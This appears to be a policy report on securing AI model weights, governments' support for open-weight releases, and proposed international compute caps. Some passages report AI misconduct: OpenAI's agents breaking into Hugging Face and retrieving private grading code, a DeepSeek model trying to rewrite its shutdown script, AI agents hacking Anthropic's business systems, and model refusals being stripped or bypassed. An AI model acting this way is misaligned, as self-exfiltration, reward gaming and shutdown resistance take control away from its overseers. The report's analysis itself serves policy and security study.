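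| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 security was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer can isolate a stored copy of the weights, but running the model for customers requires some connection to the outside world.

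The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND suspected its assessments understated the threat, because the best state operations often stay secret for years.

RAND's levels may also need revising because AI has become much better at hacking since 2024. RAND sorts attackers by resources such as money, staff and skill, and AI agents can now supply some of the skill. A small criminal group can probably now use cheap exploits from models such as GLM-5.3 to do some of what RAND expected only from larger groups.

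### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic guards its weights under a standard called ASL-3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's list of attackers the standard covers, including criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This coverage is close to RAND's level 3. But in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state from the standard, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

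Anthropic's position had changed little by August 2026, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still did not claim to be able to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws, and said that no leading developer currently could. It listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing traffic, but redacted its caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

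Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) raised the company's security standard for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis, describes the new standard, Security Level 2+, as RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers, which places it between RAND's levels 2 and 3. The newsletter welcomed the change but noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

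OpenAI, Meta and xAI do not appear to have said publicly which of RAND's levels they meet. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate. Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

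The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models from unauthorised access and theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the accompanying code of practice, providers base their security goals on the threats they can foresee and test their defences with simulated attacks.

Competition discourages companies from going further. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company now ties some of its commitments to what other developers do, because it fears falling behind them. The newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the policy recommends RAND's level 4 for the whole industry.

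This reasoning has some merit. If several companies have models of similar ability, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security, so expensive protection at a single company may only redirect the attack. But if every company waits for the others, none reaches level 4.

Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. According to the blogger's commentary, the company is spreading its models across new computing providers, some with weaker security than others. It also thinks attackers' skills are improving faster than defences. As companies make it harder to misuse a model through a customer account, or to copy its skills by training another model on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

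### Incidents in 2026

In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device around 30 September and saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Officials believe the aim was to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

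A microphone can pick up research ideas, though not a file of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to give away a valuable technique. Such leaks matter for facility caps too, because a more efficient training method lets anyone who has it do more with the computing that a cap allows.

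Later that month the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

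The intrusion is weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights, because a company can guard its models far better than its payroll. But it shows how outside software can let an attacker into a company that takes security seriously. Internal messages could also help a later attacker learn who has access to the weights.

In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. The key let them use several models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, and Anthropic cut off their access to the models within 90 minutes of learning about it.

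A model might also copy its own weights to machines outside the developer's control, a risk that the EU's code of practice covers. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some of the agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). METR's investigation found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Even so, a security team that plans only for human thieves would overlook a model already running on the developer's own computers.

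### Why the lack of confirmed thefts proves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. Earlier leaks happened in other ways. RAND's examples are LLaMA, which Meta had already shared with approved researchers, and arguably a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

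The clean record is some evidence against theft by criminals who publish what they take, because a leaked model would soon attract attention. It is much weaker evidence against theft by states. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

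### How theft differs from open release

Theft and open release both give weights to people the developer doesn't control. Their effects differ a great deal, mainly because a thief can choose whether to share the model.

| | Open release | A state steals the file and keeps it | A criminal steals the file and leaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | Anyone | One government and its chosen partners | The criminal, then anyone |
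| Does it spread? | Immediately and permanently | Possibly never | Permanently, once it is online |
| Which safeguards come with it? | Refusal training and any cuts to the training data | Usually refusal training, without the developer's filters | Usually refusal training, without the developer's filters |
| Are there chips to run it? | Depends on the user | Probably, in existing facilities | The criminal may have to rent them |

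A stolen model may be more dangerous than an equally capable published one. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can limit its dangerous abilities first, as Moonshot did when it removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The developer of a closed model can leave those abilities in and rely on filters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable is available to the public with stricter filters, while Mythos is only for invited organisations. Those filters run separately from the weights, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

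The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip a model's safeguards and distribute the altered version widely. This would resemble an open release that nobody had tested or prepared for.

Criminals have less to gain from stealing a model than its cost suggests. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, so a criminal who waits can probably download something comparable instead. Criminals would gain more from theft if developers stopped publishing strong models, or if the thief could steal an unreleased model.

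A state has more reason to steal weights. A lead of a few months may matter to its armed forces or intelligence services. It can also study the stolen model for weaknesses and train it further on its own clusters, starting from work that cost a rival hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that wants to keep this advantage has to keep the weights secret, so fewer people could misuse the model than after a public release, but nobody outside would know to prepare for its misuse.

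### Guarding a few declared sites

Under a facility cap, states would concentrate large-scale training in a few monitored sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights at a few sites as well, because inspectors can monitor a model's use only if they can monitor every place that runs it. A single stolen copy would defeat this arrangement, since whoever held it could run the model at an unmonitored site.

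Having fewer sites makes the weights easier to guard, since fewer buildings and people need protection. Suppose that twenty sites each hold a copy and that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of success at each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing weights from each site, cutting the number of sites from twenty to two lowers the chance of at least one theft from 64 percent to about 10 percent. But two famous sites holding the most capable models would attract much more effort than twenty ordinary ones. If the extra effort raised the attacker's chance to 40 percent per site, the chance of at least one theft would return to 64 percent. Concentration therefore helps as long as the attacker's chance at each site rises less than eightfold, which depends on how much the owners spend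 on guarding the sites.

A treaty would also reveal the location of sites to rivals, because states would have to declare them. States would also have to admit inspectors, who might be spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that another party must be able to verify security against insider threats. RAND's level 5 strictly limits who may enter and what they may carry, so the treaty would have to reconcile those limits with inspection.

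Stolen weights would also stay valuable for longer under a cap. At present, a stolen model falls behind within months as developers train better ones. If a cap stopped them from doing so, a stolen copy of the best model could remain unsurpassed for years. A state could run that copy in one of its declared facilities without adding chips, so inspectors who only counted chips would not detect it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns, citing RAND's work, that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. If a cap took effect before then, the most valuable weights would be in a few known places that their owners could not yet defend against those states.

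## Governments that back open-weight releases

Securing a computing facility does not stop the spread of weights that their owner intends to publish, and several governments want their developers to publish. In the summer of 2025, China and the United States both made support for open models part of national policy, and smaller countries were already funding their own open models. China and the United States grew more wary during 2026, but their leading developers have continued to release weights.

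### China's open-source plans

China's central government set out its plan for spreading AI through the economy in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), better known as AI Plus. The plan stresses the value of a thriving open-source ecosystem. GMT8 Press' *State Council* (2025) lists some of its measures: support for open-source communities, rewards for their contributors, and encouragement for universities to give students credit for such work. A later plan for industry, which appeared in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, aims to make China's open-source ecosystem a world leader.

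These measures reward open work but do not require any company to publish its weights. Local government funding is even less tied to openness. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced about 1 billion yuan in subsidies for computing, models and training data, which help developers whether or not they publish their weights.

That same month, China made a similar case to other countries. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan called for cross-border open-source communities, freer sharing of basic technical resources, and safety guidelines for open-source work. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) sees China's diplomacy as a bid for influence. He notes that Chinese guidelines set a target of at least 20 international technical standards, and he argues that countries that build on Chinese models become dependent on China.

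The argument about standards is stronger than the one about dependence, because China can't withdraw a file that a foreign company has already downloaded, though it could withhold the next version. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article from the same critic, also concedes that someone who runs the model on their own machines sends no data to China, but adds that a copy running in America still repeats the Chinese government's line on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

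Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control over AI, and hasn't settled how to balance them. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a final decision. Webster notes that Xi's next theme was keeping AI safe and controllable. The phrase about openness also dates back to a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

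### Why Chinese companies publish

Chinese companies had commercial reasons to release open-weight models well before the AI Plus plan. DeepSeek released R1 seven months before the plan, and Alibaba had released open Qwen models even earlier. In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues at Stanford judge that state support contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but was not the only cause.

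A strong open model is good advertising for a little-known company. Researchers at these companies say it earns them credibility abroad, and Webster adds that DeepSeek's sudden fame showed other start-ups how to attract investors and staff. Competition then put pressure on companies with closed models. The head of Baidu, one of China's largest technology firms, had been among the country's loudest defenders of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

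The companies make money from openness in different ways. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so people who build on Qwen may end up renting its servers. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business and uses its licence instead. According to Just Security, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use Kimi K3 commercially. DeepSeek, by contrast, has loosened its licence, which restricted large commercial users in 2024 and now allows almost anything.

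These companies have gained many users by publishing their models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. The share of adapted models is better evidence of real use than the share of downloads, because adapting and uploading a model takes more effort than downloading one.

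The shortage of chips gives both Chinese companies and the Chinese state a reason to publish model weights. Webster explains that American export controls leave Chinese developers with too few advanced chips to serve many users while also training their next models. When they publish the weights, other people supply the chips to run the model. The state gains a way to counter the controls, because cheap Chinese models undercut the American companies that the controls were meant to keep ahead. A facility cap could leave developers elsewhere short of computing power too, and they might then publish for the same reason.

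### Beijing's export rules

The Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster inferred that it didn't consider any of them an unacceptable risk. He thought the risk of cyberattacks on China might change its mind, but that a threat to Communist Party rule was unlikely to, because the state already monitors the platforms that a dissident would need.

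In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought the rules might soon change, now that models like GLM-5.2 were catching up with the world's best.

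On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries issued a notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposing to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export controls. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering certain transfers at once. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text, the commerce ministry explained how it would treat AI models.

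| How a restricted AI technology reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | No control |
| Someone has already published it | No control |
| The company publishes it as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| The company installs it on its own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence |
| The company installs it on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

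The draft therefore makes it easier to release a model to the whole world than to install it on one foreign customer's servers. This fits a policy that treats open models as a source of influence and custom installations as a transfer of valuable know-how, but it makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse.

The ministry did cite misuse as one of its reasons. It wants to ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and to restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws, because terrorists or other hostile groups might use such tools against vital infrastructure. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can also search for flaws. If officials decide that a model's capabilities bring it under the ban, the easy licence for open-source releases may not help its developer much.

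By 22 October the first companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying companies can carry on "as usual". Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but isn't doing so.

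The exemption for published technology limits that power. Once a company has released a model, the draft no longer controls it, so officials would have to act before each release. The ministry also plans to drop technologies from the list when they stop being advanced. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the controls as targeting top-ranked models. If the controls follow the rankings, a model that officials consider too dangerous to release this year might become exportable later only because better models have overtaken it.

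### Delays and reviews by the companies

Chinese developers have also started to check models more carefully before releasing them. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reports that until then only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

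Two weeks is enough time to warn the maintainers of some important programs, but not to fix a thousand serious flaws and install the repairs everywhere. The delay did even less to strengthen the model's refusals, which Anthropic's researchers later got around with simple techniques. The delay matters mainly as a precedent, because Zhipu had accepted that a model could be too good at hacking to publish on the day it was announced. In October, Moonshot went further by training some of that skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

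DeepSeek turned the idea into a procedure on 3 December. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes a policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each field, the company compares a new model with the best models already available:

- L1 means the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after the usual safety assessments.
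- L2 means it equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release, after extra analysis and measures to reduce the risk.
- L3 means it equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish it only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval to offer a DeepSeek model on the company's own website doesn't count as approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek will test each model without the filters that run on its servers. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had shown that removing the filters can make a model less safe. In its tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters and 12 percent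 of the time with them.

The L1 category has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, because the standard rises whenever anyone publishes a better model. Suppose DeepSeek judged hacking ability by ExploitBench scores alone. A model that scored 50 percent would have needed committee approval in July, when Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at about 32 percent. By September, after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, the same model would have counted as L1. The red lines for L3 depend less on what competitors do, but DeepSeek decides for itself whether a model is safely short of them. Liu doubts that any company will follow its voluntary rules when safety conflicts with profit.

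### The United States

American policy favoured open models under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted open models because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

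President Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It said open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research. It left each developer to decide whether to release a model openly, and promised a supportive environment, including better access to computing for start-ups and academics. The plan also told officials to study the national security risks of Chinese models.

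The US and Chinese governments each wanted the world's programmers to build on their own country's models, so neither had much reason to be the first to restrict its companies.

Since then the United States has become stricter about some closed models. RANE reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. In August, Axios wrote that the administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models too, as they began to rival closed ones.

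Much of the debate, however, is about Chinese models rather than open weights as such. A Just Security article suggests that the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting these models, under the powers it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The article also calls for tighter chip controls, and cites a White House official who said that Moonshot had used advanced chips in Thailand and trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. A hosting ban would move some American businesses from Kimi to Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open. It would not prevent misuse of those two models, or of copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

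### Smaller states that pay for models

Smaller countries back open-weight releases mostly to depend less on foreign suppliers. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. A country without such clusters has to rent access to a foreign model or download an open one, which it can then run without depending on the supplier.

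Some governments pay to have models built. Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that makes the open-weight Falcon models. France's public investment bank has put money into Mistral. India subsidises chips for start-ups to train models in Indian languages. South Korea has given chips and data to competing teams and expects them to release their models openly.

Switzerland has gone furthest in openness. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its training data and code as well as its weights. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

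6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is nearly as much as the final training run of GLM-5. Apertus is a far weaker model and was never a serious danger, but it shows that a country of nine million people can already carry out a training run of this size.

### What a release does to a facility cap

Someone with sixteen H100s, the strictest proposed limit, would need 34 years to repeat GLM-5's final training run, but could download the published weights in an afternoon. A government that allows a release can therefore undo much of what the limit was meant to achieve in every other country.

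That government won't bear most of the consequences. If it considers only its own interests, it will favour a release whenever

national benefit > national share of the harm × total expected harm.

If harm falls on countries in proportion to the size of their economies, a country with 1 percent of the world economy would bear $100 million of the harm from a release expected to cause $10 billion of harm worldwide. The release would be worthwhile for that country if it gained more than $100 million, even if the world as a whole lost. But a government that ignores harm abroad will also ignore benefits abroad, so it may hold back models that would greatly help other countries. Such a government is more likely to err by releasing a model that excels at building exploits, and by withholding one that diagnoses crop disease.

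How much an agreement could do about a release depends on who makes it and when the model was trained.

If a country outside the agreement trains a model on a cluster forbidden to the parties and publishes it, users everywhere gain, including those in the capped countries. The outsider gains the influence that China and the United States both want from open models. The parties can protest, but the outsider has broken no promise. They could cut off its supply of chips or forbid their own companies to host the model, but neither would recall copies already downloaded. Their own developers would probably complain loudest, because they would be losing customers to a competitor not bound by the limit. A few such releases could persuade parties to leave. If the United States and China both joined, outsiders would together have only about a tenth of the world's cluster performance and would struggle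 to match the best models. But as Apertus shows, they would need far less than that to train a model well beyond what sixteen chips could produce.

A party might instead publish a model that it trained before the agreement. Publishing requires no cluster, so an agreement that limits only facilities would not prohibit this. The owner of the best model would have little to gain, because publishing would give away its lead. A runner-up has more reason to publish, since it can take customers from the leader by offering a model that is nearly as good and free. The leader would object, as would any government that feared misuse, but countries without a model of their own might welcome the release. Like stolen weights, the published model would stay close to the best for longer under a cap, so attackers would have more time to adapt it and defenders would have more time to prepare.

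An approaching deadline could make this worse, because developers might hurry to publish before the agreement took effect. China's ministries faced a similar problem with their export list. They required registration from the day they published the draft, including for transfers already under way. Negotiators could do the same, but only if the parties were willing to be bound before agreeing on the final text.

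Publishing a model is hardest to object to when a party trained it entirely within the limits, because the agreement permitted the training and the countries with the fewest chips gain the most. But permitted runs can add up. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, for example, if each country started from the weights the last one published, seven successive runs would use slightly more computing in total than GLM-5's final run, without any country exceeding the limit. Seven short runs may not produce as good a model as one long run, but Zhipu's gains between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show how much further training can improve a good model. To prevent this, an agreement would have to count all the computing used to train a model, including computing used by other countries. Inspectors could do that only if developers kept honest records of where their weights came from.

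### The case for letting states publish

Gomes argues that restricting open models may move the risk somewhere less visible. He expects people who can't get a model legally to turn to informal channels and to suppliers beyond regulators' reach. His best evidence comes from chip controls. In 2025 American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But smugglers got around those controls because the chips were already on sale to other buyers, whereas outsiders can get an unpublished model only if somebody steals or leaks it.

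Open models can also help defenders in ways that closed ones don't. Axios reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked the work.

The most important argument for a treaty is that open release could make a cap easier to accept. Most countries can't train a leading model, so they would give up little by signing, but they would be agreeing that a few monitored sites, mostly in America and China, would hold the best AI. If those sites published some of their models, the other signatories would share the benefit and could adapt the models to their own languages and laws without asking permission. China already links sharing technology to joining an international body to some extent. Its commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports for joint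 projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

But open weights are a poor reward for joining an agreement, because countries that stay out can download them too. Publishing them makes a cap easier to refuse as well as easier to accept. Hosted access can be limited to members, but it leaves them dependent on a foreign provider, and Gomes and many smaller governments want to escape that.

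Parties could try to get around this by publishing useful models that fall short of an agreed level of dangerous ability, and offering members the more dangerous ones as a hosted service. Moonshot and DeepSeek have each taken a step in that direction without a treaty. Governments would have to agree on how to measure the danger, and the two that matter most, China and the United States, have only just begun to talk. They set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, with a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

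## What a facility cap would and would not stop

No government has adopted a facility cap. The detailed proposals come from researchers and campaigners. The loosest would permit training runs a thousand times as large as the strictest would. All would mainly restrict new models, and none includes a practical way to take back weights people have already downloaded.

### The strictest draft

The November 2025 draft agreement is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They list misuse among the dangers a halt would reduce, but they didn't choose their limits to address it.

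Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce four limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that is older than the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must first get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
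- Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

The limit on clusters covers memory as well as speed. A cluster's chips can't have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s. Sixteen H200s would pass a test of speed alone, but they have 2,256 gigabytes, so the draft would allow only nine. Nine can't hold Kimi K3, which takes up 1.4 terabytes. An unmonitored user would have to keep part of that model in ordinary server memory, which the draft doesn't count, and the work would be slower. Nine H200s would easily hold GLM-5.3 and the trillion-parameter models that researchers stripped of their refusals on eight H200s.

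Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. They assume 50 percent efficiency and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at twice its usual speed. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40 percent efficiency, the times would be 18 days and five years. The same chips would take between ten weeks and six months to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training. A group with an unmonitored cluster of this size would therefore need years to train a forbidden new model, but could exceed the post-training limit on an existing model within about six months.

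Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. They write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them," and their draft aims only to prevent large modifications. Monitored facilities could also keep running old models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, likewise assumes that companies would stop frontier research but could still serve their existing models.

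In a separate post on its thresholds, MIRI says it would rather limit what models can do, but that nobody can measure this until a model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about a million dollars. One reader pointed out that this is far below the thresholds in existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶.

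### Looser limits and newer plans

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute one set of limits to Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and another to Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti's limits most likely come from *A Narrow Path*. The table converts computing speeds to H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

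| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Monitoring above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Monitoring above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

Another proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the remaining four do not set a specific threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which developers who cross a threshold would face extra requirements.

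Miotti's and Aguirre's limits would hardly have affected the open-weight models released so far. The final training run of GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to need approval under either proposal's limit on total computing, though the cluster would have needed monitoring. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer who obeyed Miotti's limits could still train a model with more than eighteen times as much computing as GLM-5's final run. The developer could then publish the weights, unless another rule prevented it.

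Aguirre's essay proposes an unusual way of counting, in which a model's total would include its own training and fine-tuning, the preparation of its data, and the computing behind any AI output that went into it. Someone who fine-tuned GLM-5 for ten minutes would have to declare at least 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would make it harder to evade a limit by splitting a large run into small ones or by distillation (training a new model on an older one's output). The method would work for companies that keep records, but it would not help inspectors find a person who downloads a model and trains it at home.

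Aguirre would also limit how fast a model may run, to 10²⁰ operations per second, but that is too high to hinder an attacker. GLM-5.2 takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so at the limit it could process 1.25 billion tokens per second, as many as twelve full-length attempts at AISI's simulated company network would use.

An older draft that Miotti co-wrote, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, goes further because it covers deploying, transferring and possessing forbidden models as well as developing them. If such a ban applied to models trained before the treaty, every saved copy of a model above the limit would become illegal. That might persuade companies and hosting sites to delete their copies, but police couldn't find the ones on private drives.

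Most of the 2026 proposals build on these or try to gain time for them. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable, whatever the size of its facilities. In its illustration, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. It estimates that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. The limit would not affect released weights, and it would leave companies more computing for running existing models.

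### Which uses a cap restricts

The next table shows which uses of released weights a cap would restrict. The middle column assumes a cap of 5,000 H100-equivalents, close to the size below which satellites cannot reliably find a facility. The times assume chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, except for the lower figures for sixteen chips, which use Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions.

| Use of released weights | Cap of 16 chips | Cap of 5,000 chips | No cap: what limits people instead |
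|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | Does not bind | Does not bind | Very little |
| Modest further training (up to 10²² FLOP) | Does not bind: 1 to 3 weeks | Does not bind: under 2 hours | Suitable data |
| Heavy post-training (10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP) | Binds: 10 weeks to 5 years | Does not bind: 14 hours to 6 days | Practice tasks, graders and skill |
| Run one copy | Does not bind, though the largest models run slowly | Does not bind | Someone able to set it up |
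| Run thousands of copies (2,000 long attacks a day) | Binds at a single site, but not across many sites or on rented chips | Does not bind | About $92,000 a day |

A cap of several thousand chips would not constrain any of the work in the table. Five thousand H100s could repeat GLM-5's final training run in 39 days, so a cap at that level would not prevent a new model of the same class. It would affect only developers who want to go well beyond today's open-weight models. A cap of sixteen chips would clearly constrain one kind of work in the table, heavy post-training. The times listed for it assume ordinary training, and reinforcement learning would take longer.

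According to Koopmanschap and Barten's work on detection, states could probably find a facility with 10,000 H100s, but a cap at that level would not limit any misuse of existing weights. A cap of sixteen H100s would at least slow the most demanding kind of misuse, but MIRI concedes that states probably can't reliably monitor clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues say the limit might later have to fall to eight. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is still enough to hold GLM-5.3 in compressed form.

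Even an unreliable limit would have some value, because companies and universities would obey it, and they have most of the people who know how to run large post-training projects. But the people most likely to ignore it are those who already intend to use the model to break the law.

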